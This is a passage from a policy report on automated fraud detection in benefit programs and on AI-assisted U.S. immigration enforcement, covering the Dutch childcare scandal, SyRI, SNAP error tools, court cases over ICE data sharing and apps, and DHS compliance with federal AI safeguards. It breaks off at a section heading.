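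As many as 30,000 parents had to repay money, often tens of thousands of euros. Many of them were included in the group investigations or had made small mistakes, so the figure does not measure how many people the model wrongly flagged. More than 1,600 of their children went into foster care, according to Gilman, though some might have gone anyway.

The parents could go to court, but the country's highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. By then journalists, the national ombudsman and a few members of parliament had been pursuing the affair for some time. In *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, the parliamentary inquiry blamed judges and parliament as well as ministers. The government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte remained prime minister after the next election. The state promised each victim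 €30,000, with more for those who could show greater losses, but has been slow to settle the claims.

### The ruling against SyRI

While the childcare scandal was becoming public, a Dutch court stopped another system, SyRI (System Risk Indication), before anyone had shown that it harmed a particular person. SyRI combined up to 17 categories of government data, including records of work, housing, debts and benefits, to identify people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The authorities used it mainly in poor neighborhoods. A SyRI report could lead to an investigation but did not itself take anything away from anyone, and the authorities did not have to tell people about it.

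On February 5, 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that the government could use technology against fraud, but the government had refused to reveal the risk model or the indicators, so neither the court nor the people affected could check how the system worked. The court held that the law did not contain enough safeguards to justify the intrusion on privacy, and the government did not appeal.

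SyRI selected people for investigation, a stage of enforcement that American courts almost never examine. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation could challenge the SyRI law itself, without finding a person who had lost benefits because of it. The ruling is good evidence that courts can review the selection stage if the law allows this kind of lawsuit. But it came six years after the SyRI law took effect, and in 2024 the Dutch parliament passed a broader data-sharing law that critics called "Super SyRI".

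### Errors in food assistance

American states are adopting AI in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million people buy food. States run the program, but the federal government has always paid for the benefits. Under the budget law of July 2025, most states with payment error rates of 6 percent or more must pay 5 to 15 percent of their benefit costs. The charges begin in October 2027 (Lieb, 2026, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*). The national error rate was 10.62 percent in fiscal year 2025.

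A state that issues $3 billion a year in food assistance would owe $450 million at the highest charge and nothing if its error rate were below 6 percent. The systems that states have bought cost much less. The details in the table come from Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

| State | System | Cost | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | MiCARA, which combines AI with fixed rules to check cases before approval | Not given | 17,500 reviews in three months |
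| Nevada | SAS software that gives possible errors a risk score | About $1 million | $130,000 a month in overpayments found |
| West Virginia | The same SAS software | Nearly $900,000 | Due to be fully running by early 2027 |
| Florida | Machine learning to reduce errors | $4 million approved | None yet |

It is hard to tell from Michigan's figures how well its tool works. A state official testified that the tool had found more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 cases, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026). That is about $100 a case. Blake instead links the $150,000 to all 17,500 reviews, which would make it less than $9 a case. The state has not revealed how often the tool flags a correct payment. In July 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked for records of the tool's testing, and asked whether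 it makes more mistakes with complicated applications or with people who speak English as a second language.

The states say caseworkers still make every decision, and Nevada says its system has not caused any wrongful denials or delays. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports that advocates see little evidence of safeguards. Claimants sued SAS and other contractors over MiDAS, though the lawsuit did not establish that SAS was at fault.

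Most payment errors are not fraud. A caseworker may enter the wrong rent, or a family may forget to report a change in working hours. The error rate adds underpayments to overpayments, so a state that paid one family $100 too much and another $100 too little would record $200 in errors even though it had spent the right total. According to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026), the administration describes these errors as fraud, waste and abuse. Michigan's official used "errors" and "fraud" almost interchangeably, telling state senators that the tool would find the cases most likely to contain payment errors, and then that it targeted those "most likely for fraud", according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

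The main error rate also omits eligible people whom a state wrongly turns away, so a state could lower its rate by demanding so much paperwork that families with irregular incomes gave up. AI could help a caseworker correct an underpayment as easily as an overpayment, but the law gives states no comparable reward for finding people they should not have rejected. The law also creates an odd incentive by postponing the charges by up to two years for states with particularly high error rates, as the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* points out.

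### Why most fraud flags are wrong

Fraud tools have the same problem as the targeting of airline passengers, though in a milder form. Suppose that 1 percent of claimants commit fraud. A tool detects 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of honest claimants. Out of 10,000 people, 100 are committing fraud and the tool flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest people. The share of flagged people who committed fraud is

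90 / (90 + 495) = 15.4%

A tool that sounds accurate is therefore wrong about five or six of every seven people it flags. That share depends heavily on how common the problem is, as the table shows for the same tool.

| Share of cases with the problem | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 5% | 49% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 15% | 76% |

Errors are much more common than fraud, so a tool that flags errors can be right much more often than one that flags fraud. But that accuracy doesn't carry over if an agency treats error flags as signs of fraud. If 10 percent of cases contain errors and 1 percent involve fraud, at least nine out of ten cases flagged by a perfect error detector would not involve fraud.

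A low success rate is acceptable if a flag only leads a caseworker to make a phone call. The agency in the first example would make 585 calls instead of 10,000 and still find most of the fraud. Michigan's mistake was to attach a penalty to the flag, so honest people had to prove their innocence after the agency had decided against them.

### The case for data matching

Fraud became much more common during the pandemic, when states moved quickly to pay benefits online. The Government Accountability Office estimates that criminals took between $100 billion and $135 billion from unemployment insurance, or 11 to 15 percent of what the programs paid. Organized groups used stolen identities to file claims in several states at once. If the same share of claimants were fraudulent, most of the flags from the tool in the table would be correct, but the estimates measure dollars rather than claimants.

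Michigan's unemployment agency, which had falsely accused many people of fraud a few years earlier, paid more than $245 million on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022. Some of the money went to people in prison (Michigan Public, *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties*, 2023). Pandemic Unemployment Assistance, a federal program for people whom ordinary unemployment insurance did not cover, had an improper payment rate of 36 percent (Weidinger, *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud*, 2026).

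Comparing records could have prevented some of these losses. A computer can check whether a claimant is dead or in prison, or whether one bank account is receiving benefits in the names of 20 people. Miller (2026), in *Statement on the Creation of the National Fraud Detection Center*, argues for running such checks before the government pays. She cites the Treasury's Do Not Pay system, which stopped, caught or recovered $652 million in fraudulent and other improper payments in fiscal year 2023 and $11.7 billion two years later. By comparison, the Justice Department has recovered about $1.4 billion of more than $300 billion in likely pandemic fraud, or less than half a percent. Fewer than one in ten federal programs use Do Not Pay fully.

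The Do Not Pay figures are a good argument for checking early, but they do not measure accuracy. The total rose because more agencies used the system, and it does not show how many valid payments the checks delayed. MiDAS and Robodebt also began with data matching. They failed because the agencies treated a mismatch as proof without investigating its cause. A match with a prison record is usually easier to confirm or disprove than an estimate of someone's weekly income.

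Miller also wants agencies to be able to pause a payment briefly when they have documented a credible risk of fraud, with a fast process to protect legitimate recipients. The proposal depends on how fast that process is, because a family waiting for food assistance could go hungry during a delay that may not matter much to a company waiting for a federal contract payment. Her organization, the Program Integrity Alliance, has acknowledged the risk of false accusations. A June 2026 article listed in its *Insights* argues that a federal crackdown on hospices revealed a longstanding problem with false positives.

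### New federal efforts

The Department of Justice (2026) launched the National Fraud Detection Center on August 24, 2026. Prosecutors lead it, its members include the FBI, the Treasury, tax investigators and the inspectors general of many departments, and several state officials are partners. The center looks for people who defraud more than one program, whom an agency with only its own records could easily miss. The announcement attributes the center's abilities to analysts and "shared technology", so it is weak evidence that AI in particular is spreading.

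The center's targets are better protected than MiDAS's were, because prosecutors must prove a crime before a judge and jury can punish anyone. But the choice of whom to investigate still receives almost no review. Miller objects that the center can act only after the government has lost the money.

The office of the Social Security Administration's inspector general, which belongs to the center, is also interested in AI. *AI 'is changing the game' in fraud threats and prevention efforts* (Graham, 2026) quotes the office's chief strategy officer, Chad Bungard, as saying, "The government is looking towards AI to fight fraud". He added that criminals were also turning to AI. Inspectors general also audit their agencies' programs, so an office that relies on AI to find fraud may have to judge whether its own agency uses similar tools fairly.

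### Do these cases fit the argument?

| System | Run by | In use from | How it ended | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS fraud findings | A US state agency | October 2013 | The agency stopped them under outside pressure | 22 months |
| Robodebt | Australia's national government | 2015 | The government gave way during a court case | More than 4 years |
| Dutch childcare model and repayments | The national tax authority | 2013, for the model | The highest administrative court dropped the all-or-nothing rule | About 6 years |
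| SyRI | Dutch national and local authorities | 2014 | A court ruled against the law | 6 years |

These cases are evidence against the strong causal claim. Michigan and Australia automated the decision stage, where people had a right to appeal, years before ICE introduced its Hurricane Score. A simpler explanation is that governments wanted to save money. Michigan replaced investigators with software, and the Australian government expected Robodebt to improve its budget. This explanation fits the recent food assistance tools even better, because states bought them as they faced a new charge for errors, and claimants' right to a hearing stayed the same.

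Agencies automated benefit decisions even though these decisions receive more review than expedited removal or border searches. Review of MiDAS and Robodebt was thin in practice because few people appealed and courts took years, which helps explain why the errors continued. But if every slow or little-used appeal process counts as thin review, almost any government program would qualify.

Robodebt is the best evidence here for the consequence claim. The Australian government took money from hundreds of thousands of people without legal authority, and avoided a binding ruling by not appealing when it lost. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned the department's leaders in 2017 that the scheme was raising false debts. In the same year Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the Dutch tax authority, advised it to compensate a group of parents. Managers acted on neither. Staff refusing to comply could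 do little to stop Robodebt, because even if Taylor refused to raise a false debt herself, the program would keep sending letters to everyone else.

Even so, the checks on executive power eventually worked. Australia refunded the money and investigated its own ministers, and the Dutch government resigned. These are serious consequences for an executive, but they came too late for many of the victims.

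MiDAS fits less well because it did not strengthen a president. A state agency ran it, and the federal government helped to stop it. That separation is weakening. The new center brings federal investigators and state officials together, ICE's investigations branch belongs to it, and the federal government has given ICE Medicaid data. Gilman also describes how the Trump administration cited a large fraud scandal in Minnesota to justify freezing child care and welfare funds in other Democratic-led states that had no connection to it. The president did not need AI for this, but a shared federal system could produce many more suspicions of fraud for a president to cite. If that system made a mistake like Michigan's, the federal officials who pressed Michigan to stop might be responsible for it.

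## Court cases against AI-assisted immigration enforcement

Since 2025, states, unions, charities and individual immigrants have sued over the data and software that immigration agencies use. They have won several times, often within a few months. But the judges ruled on the government's data sharing, arrests or attempts to deport students, and none of the orders described below stopped an agency from using a piece of software.

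### Medicaid data

In June 2025 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) gave DHS the names, addresses and immigration status of Medicaid enrollees. CMS staff objected, and the Associated Press obtained internal emails and reported the transfer within days. In July a formal agreement gave ICE direct access to databases with records on more than 78 million people, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. ELITE needs addresses, and it draws partly on data from CMS's parent department, Health and Human Services.

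More than 20 states sued. A patient whose address had gone to ICE would probably never have known, but the states could show their own harm, because immigrants were leaving Medicaid out of fear and hospitals were treating more people who could not pay. On August 12, about two months after the first transfer, Judge Vince Chhabria temporarily barred ICE from using those states' data. He objected that the agencies had dropped ICE's longstanding policy against using Medicaid data for enforcement without the reasoned explanation that the APA requires. He did not find it generally unlawful for DHS to get records from other agencies.

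An agency that loses in court because it did not explain its decision can supply an explanation and try again. The two departments did so by November, and on December 29 Chhabria let ICE have basic details such as the addresses and birth dates of people without lawful status. He kept the ban on other data because the new policies left it "totally unclear" what else ICE would receive (quoted in a complaint by the National Health Law Program, 2026). The states' first victory delayed ICE's use of the addresses by four and a half months.

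The government then exceeded the limits on January 7, 2026, when CMS sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including some in the country legally. Chhabria warned in April that officials who could not be careful with the data would lose access to it, and in late May he paused all sharing for immigration enforcement. ICE was supposed to delete the file. In July the government admitted that CMS had accidentally sent it again while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit, and that half a dozen ICE users still had the January copy. *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026) reported that ICE had also passed the dataset to Palantir, according to court filings that month.

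When the states asked how the government knew that Palantir had deleted the data, it cited a Microsoft Teams chat in which ICE staff appeared to ask the company to do so. Palantir later told NPR that it had purged the dataset, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2026). An ICE official acknowledged that the agency could not be sure it had found every version of the file. A judge can block further transfers with an injunction but cannot easily check whether someone has already copied an address from the previous transfer into another record.

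The states learned about Palantir six months after the January transfer, because they were already in court and could demand documents. Litigation was therefore a real check, but a slow one. The government asked Judge Chhabria to let ICE have data on nearly everyone without permanent status. On September 3 he ruled instead that ICE could not have data on people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to agree on how to protect others in the country lawfully but temporarily. The order covers only the states that sued.

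### Tax data

Congress protects tax records more strictly than Medicaid records. Section 6103 of the tax code makes them confidential, with listed exceptions. One lets the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) give another agency certain information for a criminal investigation if that agency supplies the taxpayer's name and address and explains why it needs the information. In April 2025 the Treasury and DHS signed an agreement to use this exception. ICE then asked for the addresses of about 1.28 million people, and on August 7 the IRS sent it about 47,000.

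An exception for investigations of particular people is hard to apply to ICE's 1.28 million requests. Even at five minutes per request, checking whether each one met the conditions would take one official more than 50 years.

Judges disagreed about the program partly because some reviewed the agreement as written, while another reviewed how the IRS carried it out. In May 2025 Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the agreement, finding that its terms stayed within the exception, and an appeals court upheld her decision in February 2026. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly suspended the sharing in November 2025, three and a half months after the transfer, because ICE's request had not met the statute's conditions. The government appealed. In February 2026, after the IRS admitted errors, she found that it had broken the law approximately 42,695 times by giving ICE the addresses of people for whom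 ICE had not properly supplied an address, about nine in ten of those in the transfer.

Kollar-Kotelly's order stopped the IRS from sending ICE more addresses. Indira Talwani, a judge in Massachusetts, separately barred ICE from using the addresses it already had, but her order came six months after ICE received them. Judges have also blocked an attempt to share data about people who receive food assistance.

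The tax cases fit poorly with the strong causal claim. Tax records are among the best-protected data the government holds, and a lawsuit was almost certain. ICE asked for the records anyway, presumably because they contained recent addresses.

### ELITE and Mobile Fortify in Oregon

The Oregon case M-J-M-A v. Wamsley produced the fullest sworn account of how ICE officers use their software. It began as a habeas petition for one woman. The day after her arrest, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai ordered the officers involved to answer questions in court. ICE released her within four days, which would often end such a case, but Kasubhai held the hearing in December 2025.

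Officers said ELITE marks people with an "immigration nexus", which can mean only that they have had past contact with the immigration authorities. The map can therefore include people who came legally and later became citizens. One officer testified that the app's leads were generally "not accurate", according to Biometric Update. Another had photographed the woman with Mobile Fortify. The first search returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure it was her, and a second search returned someone else. An officer also testified to verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day.

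Kasubhai issued a short order on February 4, 2026, and explained it in an opinion on February 27. Federal law lets immigration officers arrest someone without a warrant only if they have reason to believe that the person is in the country unlawfully and is likely to escape before the officers can get a warrant. He found that ICE was making warrantless arrests in Oregon without considering whether the person was likely to escape. He treated this practice as a final agency action, which he could review under the APA, even though it was not a written policy. ICE must now assess each person's likelihood of escape before a warrantless arrest and report on these arrests every 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

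The injunction limits what ICE can do with its software's output, because an address or a face match is little help in predicting whether someone will flee. But Kasubhai discussed the tools only as evidence. He let officers keep using both apps, though he warned that the data could be wrong and could lead officers to people who were lawfully present.

The order came eight months after ICE began using ELITE's language model. Nearly five of those months passed before anyone sued, and the court took a little over three to rule. Much of the delay was therefore due to people not knowing how ICE was finding them. ICE's forms recorded 1,174 arrests in Oregon from October to December 2025, according to the University of Washington's *New data on PNW immigration enforcement reveal powerful surge in late 2025* (2026). ICE presumably had warrants for some of these people, but the injunction came too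 late to prevent the arrests of the others.

ICE argued that a January 2026 memo, which told officers to record why each person was likely to escape, had already solved the problem. It appealed the injunction in April and a class certification order in July. Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons* describes the group's attempt to have the second appeal dismissed because the government had not asked permission to bring it. On August 31 Kasubhai refused to suspend his orders during the appeals. On November 2, 2026, nine months after the plaintiffs had won, he found that ICE had "consistently failed" to follow the injunction, according to the docket in Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

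### Other challenges to face recognition

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS in January 2026 over its use of Mobile Fortify away from the border. That month, the ACLU also sued over suspicionless stops and racial profiling in Minnesota and cited officers' use of face recognition as part of the pattern, according to *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* (Hendrix, 2026).

The clearest ruling on a face match comes from ordinary policing. In 2024 police in Florence, Kentucky, jailed Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud after face recognition software matched him to a suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith let his lawsuit against the detective proceed. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Meredith held that the Constitution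 forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime.

Meredith has decided that relying on the match alone would be unlawful, but not whether the detective did so. The same reasoning would apply to an ICE officer, but Osorio is suing a local detective for damages, and the Supreme Court has made such suits against federal officers almost impossible. An immigration officer can also usually point to something besides the match, such as a license plate or a location. The ruling doesn't settle how much corroboration is enough, or whether a second piece of software can provide it.

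### Students, visas and speech

The government reversed course fastest after a simple database search. In spring 2025 ICE compared the names of about 1.3 million foreign students with a national criminal records index and found about 6,400 matches. It then terminated thousands of students' records in the system that tracks their legal status. Some of these students had only a dismissed charge or a traffic offense. Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and dozens of judges ordered ICE to restore records. On April 25, within about a month of the first mass terminations, the government announced that it would reactivate the records.

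The students could act quickly because their universities noticed the change and told them. Each had suffered a specific loss and could challenge it before a local judge. Even someone who didn't understand the matching program could see that a dismissed charge was a bad reason to end a person's studies.

Two associations of university teachers and scholars sued in March 2025 over a campaign of arrests and visa revocations against pro-Palestinian students and academics, during which the State Department announced Catch and Revoke. After a trial, Judge William Young ruled on September 30 that officials had violated the First Amendment by singling people out for their political views. In January 2026 he ordered a remedy that covers only the associations' members. If the government changes a member's immigration status, courts must presume retaliation unless the government proves otherwise. The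 government appealed.

Young ruled on the officials' motives, so it made little difference whether they had found their targets with AI or on a website. In October 2025, three unions challenged the government's monitoring of social media itself. Their case comes closer to testing the software, because they argue that the monitoring discourages members from speaking, whether or not anyone loses a visa.

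People who sued over their own arrests had mixed results. Rümeysa Öztürk, a Tufts University student who had co-written an opinion article about Israel, spent about six weeks in detention before a judge freed her. A judge also released Mahmoud Khalil after 104 days, but in January 2026 an appeals court ruled 2–1 that the judge had lacked the power to hear the case and that Khalil had to raise his constitutional claims through the immigration courts first.

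### Which claims succeeded

| Tool or data flow | In use from | First order against the government | Time taken | Main ground | Later developments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match of student names with criminal records | Spring 2025 | April 2025 | Under a month | APA and due process | Government reversed course |
| Medicaid data | June 2025 | August 12, 2025 | 2 months | APA: no adequate reasons | Narrowed in December 2025; scope under negotiation in September 2026 |
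| Tax addresses | August 7, 2025 | November 21, 2025 | 3½ months | APA and tax privacy statute | Appealed |
| Campaign against pro-Palestinian academics | March 2025 | September 30, 2025 | Almost 7 months | First Amendment | Remedy limited to members; appealed |
| ELITE and Mobile Fortify in Oregon | May and June 2025 | February 4, 2026 | About 8 months | APA and immigration statute | Appealed; ICE found in breach in November 2026 |

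Judges restricted the use of data in two of these five disputes, protected students or scholars in two others, and restricted how officers make arrests in the fifth.

The APA was the main legal basis for these challenges. It let states and organizations challenge a practice as a whole and enforce statutes that they might not have been able to sue under directly. Privacy claims succeeded where Congress had written precise conditions, as in the tax code. In the Medicaid case, the states also cited the Privacy Act and the federal health privacy law, but Chhabria's orders depended on whether the agencies' reasoning was adequate.

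Fourth Amendment claims have so far succeeded less, even though no other part of the Constitution deals as directly with stops and arrests. The Supreme Court suspended the Los Angeles order on street stops, and Kasubhai could rely on the stricter wording of the immigration statute, which Congress could change.

A judge can decide cases on these grounds, such as whether an agency gave reasons, met a statutory condition or punished speech, without learning anything about how an AI program works. That makes the cases quicker to win, but it also lets an agency comply with every one of these rulings and keep a tool that is wrong most of the time.

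### Lawsuits that reveal a tool

Some plaintiffs sue only to get documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask a federal agency for records and sue if it refuses. Such suits produced the data on ICE's detention software, the longer internal lists of AI tools at ICE and CBP, and much of what the public knows about asylum text matching. In its April 2026 complaint against DHS and CMS, the National Health Law Program objected that the government still had not disclosed the full extent of the Medicaid data sharing, nine months after the states sued over it.

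The act exempts records that would reveal certain law enforcement techniques, and a requester generally cannot overcome that exemption by showing a good reason to want them. A plaintiff in an ordinary lawsuit has a better chance of getting such records, because a judge can weigh the need for the evidence against the harm of disclosing it. In September 2026 Kasubhai ordered ICE to hand over documents that it had withheld or redacted as sensitive to law enforcement. He also let the plaintiffs investigate why data from one officer was missing. Some of the filings are under seal, so the plaintiffs' lawyers may see evidence that the public cannot.

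Lawsuits can also bring records to light as a by-product. A suit by people who had observed ICE operations in Maine produced the records that Kimery used to show how ICE files can feed border screening. In a California case about arrest tactics, a judge ordered the government to copy the contents of agents' phones, on which officers run ELITE and Mobile Fortify. When the government did not comply, the judge held it in contempt and fined it $500 a day, according to Law360's *Fed. Gov't Held In Contempt By Judge Over ICE Phone Data*. A year of fines at that rate would total $182,500, a tiny fraction of ICE's regular budget of about $10 billion.

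### How much the courts constrained ICE

Courts have intervened in how the government uses data and targeting in immigration enforcement. Judges stopped or limited four federal programs within eight months of their start, whereas Australia's Robodebt ran for more than four years. They did so even though their powers are weakest in immigration cases, and they made officers explain a targeting tool under oath. The government also backed down on the student records while most of the cases were still at an early stage.

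It is harder to find cases in which courts undid past actions. ICE had the Medicaid and tax addresses before any judge restricted the sharing. The Medicaid order protects people in only some states, Young's remedy protects only members of two associations, and Kasubhai's injunction applies only in Oregon. An officer in a neighboring state can use the same map and app without making the reports Kasubhai requires. One of the detention rulings has already been reversed on appeal, and others could be.

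Compliance with court orders may be the larger problem. In January 2026 a federal judge in Minnesota listed 96 court orders that ICE had violated in 74 cases, according to Hendrix. The list appeared in a detention case and is not evidence about software, but together with the Oregon finding it suggests that rulings against ICE are less effective than rulings against most agencies. Some of the failures may be due to incompetence, since sending the same forbidden Medicaid file twice looks more careless than deliberate.

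These cases are also a sample biased in both directions. Lawyers choose strong facts and, where they can, sympathetic courts, so plaintiffs would probably succeed less often if they challenged every program. But people can't sue over tools they don't know about. A leak exposed the Medicaid transfer, universities noticed the student terminations, and the Oregon officers testified because one judge insisted on hearing from them after the woman they had arrested was free. ICE listed 51 uses of AI in January 2026, and the Oregon hearing showed how officers used two of them.

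## Audits of agencies and studies of human reviewers

Judges never review most enforcement software, so the checks on it are mainly inside the executive branch. Federal rules require agencies to test their riskiest AI, auditors examine whether they did, and officers are supposed to check the output before acting on it. Haim (2024), in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that internal rules can achieve more than lawsuits because courts review isolated cases and know little about how an agency works. For example, repeated lawsuits and reforms failed to fix Social Security's disability decisions, while internal measures have sometimes done better. Haim also notes that internal rules may fail, for example because staff resist them or have incentives that conflict with them.

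### The federal safeguards

OMB's 2025 memorandum sets minimum practices for high-impact uses. Several of them have qualifications that leave the agency to decide how much to do.

| Safeguard | What the agency must do | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the AI before deployment, by examining its outputs if the vendor keeps the code secret | |
| Impact assessment | Record the purpose, the quality of the data and the effects on privacy and civil rights | The independent reviewer works for the same agency |
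| Monitoring | Look for harm and declining performance after deployment | "Where feasible" |
| Training | Teach operators to interpret the output | The agency sets the schedule |
| Oversight and fail-safe | Keep people accountable and limit the damage from a failure | Fail-safe only "when practicable" |
| Appeal | Offer a timely human review and a chance to contest the result | "When appropriate" |
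| Feedback | Let users and the public comment | "Where appropriate" |

The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of foreign nationals, face recognition by law enforcement, vehicle tracking and detection of benefit fraud. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they followed the practices, and had to stop any high-impact use that did not comply.

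An agency has three ways to avoid stopping a tool. It can decide that the tool is not high-impact. Its chief AI officer can waive a requirement after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical operations. Or it can run the tool as a pilot that is limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer.

The agency makes all three decisions itself, although Vought requires it to report waivers to OMB within 30 days and to publish summaries. The memorandum also states that it creates no rights for the public. Someone arrested because of an untested app could cite the missing test in a lawsuit, but would have difficulty suing over the missing test itself.

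The Biden administration explicitly required agencies to check whether a tool performed worse for some demographic groups, but the new 2025 memorandum does not repeat this requirement, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). Agencies must still consider unlawful discrimination in their impact assessments, but they could do so without measuring error rates by race or sex.

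### What agencies had done by the deadline

Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards. This figure measures what agencies disclosed. An agency may have tested a tool and forgotten to report it, and some may have finished the work between compiling their inventories and the April deadline.

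In July 2026, three months late, Homeland Security filled in most of the missing inventory entries for its roughly 50 high-impact uses. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked in comments to FedScoop what had been happening between April and July. The inventory does not show whether the department put the safeguards in place on time and reported them late, or kept using tools that it should have stopped using.

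In January 2026, eight months after officers began using Mobile Fortify, DHS listed the app's impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, training, fail-safe and user feedback as "in progress". Testing and the appeal process were also unfinished. ICE had not necessarily broken the rules, because the deadline was still more than two months away, but officers had been scanning people's faces all that time before these safeguards were finished.

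In a later version of the entry, dated June 12, ICE states that "sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", according to EconoTimes. The entry gives no monitoring results or error rate.

ICE's license plate tool became operational in September 2025. In January 2026, ICE classified it as high-impact and listed its safeguards as in progress. By July, ICE had relabeled it a pilot and deleted the safeguard entries without giving a reason. As a pilot, the tool no longer has to meet the minimum practices in full. ICE may have reduced its use to a small trial, but the change also meant the agency did not have to finish the safeguards or stop using the tool. Under the rules, people should be able to opt out of a pilot "when possible", but drivers passing a camera can hardly do so.

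The unexplained downgrade of CBP's identity app for travelers is the most puzzling of the three changes because CBP had already filled in the safeguards. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop that CBP "had previously done the work, but then deleted the evidence of it".

Other entries improved. DHS gave a reason for downgrading a search tool for visa data, and it reclassified an airport screening tool called Answer Engine as high-impact. But it then listed an appeal process for Answer Engine as not applicable, although Bowman thought the tool could lead officials to detain someone or stop them from traveling.

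Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reports that a new directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses. OMB's conditions for waivers still apply to the minimum practices, but not to stricter limits the department has set for itself.

### What the auditors found

DHS's own inspector general and GAO both audit the department. They can publish embarrassing findings, but neither can order it to stop using a tool.

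The DHS inspector general's first broad audit of AI, released in early 2025, made 20 recommendations, and DHS agreed with them, according to Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The auditors credited the department with appointing a chief AI officer and issuing AI guidance. But they found little evidence that it was making sure its AI complied with privacy and civil rights requirements, according to Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says*. DHS also had no formal process for verifying what its agencies reported about their AI. The audit covered the Biden years, so these weaknesses predate the current enforcement campaign.

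GAO had found the same problem on a small scale in early 2024. The department's inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, and officials told GAO that one of them was not AI.

GAO's *Law Enforcement* (2024), a review of surveillance technology, provides stronger evidence for the consequence claim. It found that DHS agencies used more than 20 kinds of monitoring technology, including license plate readers and face recognition. DHS was writing rules for checking AI for bias, but had no such rules that covered all of its monitoring technology. Agencies could consult the DHS Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties but did not have to. GAO recommended that the office develop a procedure for assessing each technology before use, and DHS agreed.

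In June 2025 DHS asked GAO to close that recommendation and a related one because it had sent layoff notices to the civil rights office's employees. GAO refused, noting that a statute provides for the head of that office. With these cuts, the executive clearly weakened one of its own checks. The cuts did not require AI, but they came within weeks of ICE introducing Mobile Fortify and ELITE.

The inspector general has continued to find problems. *DHS watchdog finds TSA lacked oversight of vendor access to passenger ID* (Kimery, 2026) reported in September that a supplier of airport identity checks could extract images of travelers' passports and driver's licenses without the Transportation Security Administration knowing. In February the inspector general had announced eight reviews of immigration enforcement (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2026). They cover the department's handling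 of biometric data, ICE's use of expedited removal and efforts to prevent the arrest of US citizens. None is specifically about software that ranks or locates people.

Audits can also reach opposite conclusions when they check different things. According to EconoTimes, GAO found in February 2026 that DHS's January AI inventory contained the required information. But Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, conclude that DHS and ICE have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. GAO was probably checking whether DHS had answered the questions, so an answer of "in progress" would have counted.

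### Whether immigration agencies are worse

Poor compliance is a general problem. GAO found faults in most agencies' inventories, and it reported in 2023 that only 10 of 23 agencies had carried out all the AI requirements that applied to them. FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications* reports that Justice Department agencies other than the FBI also had unfinished assessments. The FBI's backlog of AI reviews averaged 170 days in 2024, according to Biometric Update.

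Simple arithmetic supports the same conclusion. Homeland Security has about 12 percent of the government's high-impact uses. Suppose that its share of the deployed ones is similar and that every one of its entries was incomplete. For the government-wide figure to reach 85 percent, the share of incomplete entries in other departments would still have to be

(0.85 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12) = 0.83

or 83 percent. Many of the uses in other departments are in Veterans Affairs hospitals, where patients can sue for malpractice. Thin court review is therefore not needed to explain why agencies neglect these rules.

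Homeland Security stands out for how often it exempts its tools from the high-impact rules, and it was already doing so under President Biden. It first classified 33 percent of its 2024 uses as affecting safety or rights, then reduced the share to about 20 percent by downgrading several immigration tools, according to New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory*. Of the 32 downgrades Brookings traced across the government between 2024 and 2025, nine were law enforcement uses at Justice.

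The same lapse can matter more in immigration enforcement, where a family living at an address on ELITE's map has few protections against an error. If a hospital fails to document its tests of a diagnostic program, a doctor, a licensing board or a malpractice lawyer may still catch the program's errors.

### Whether human reviewers catch errors

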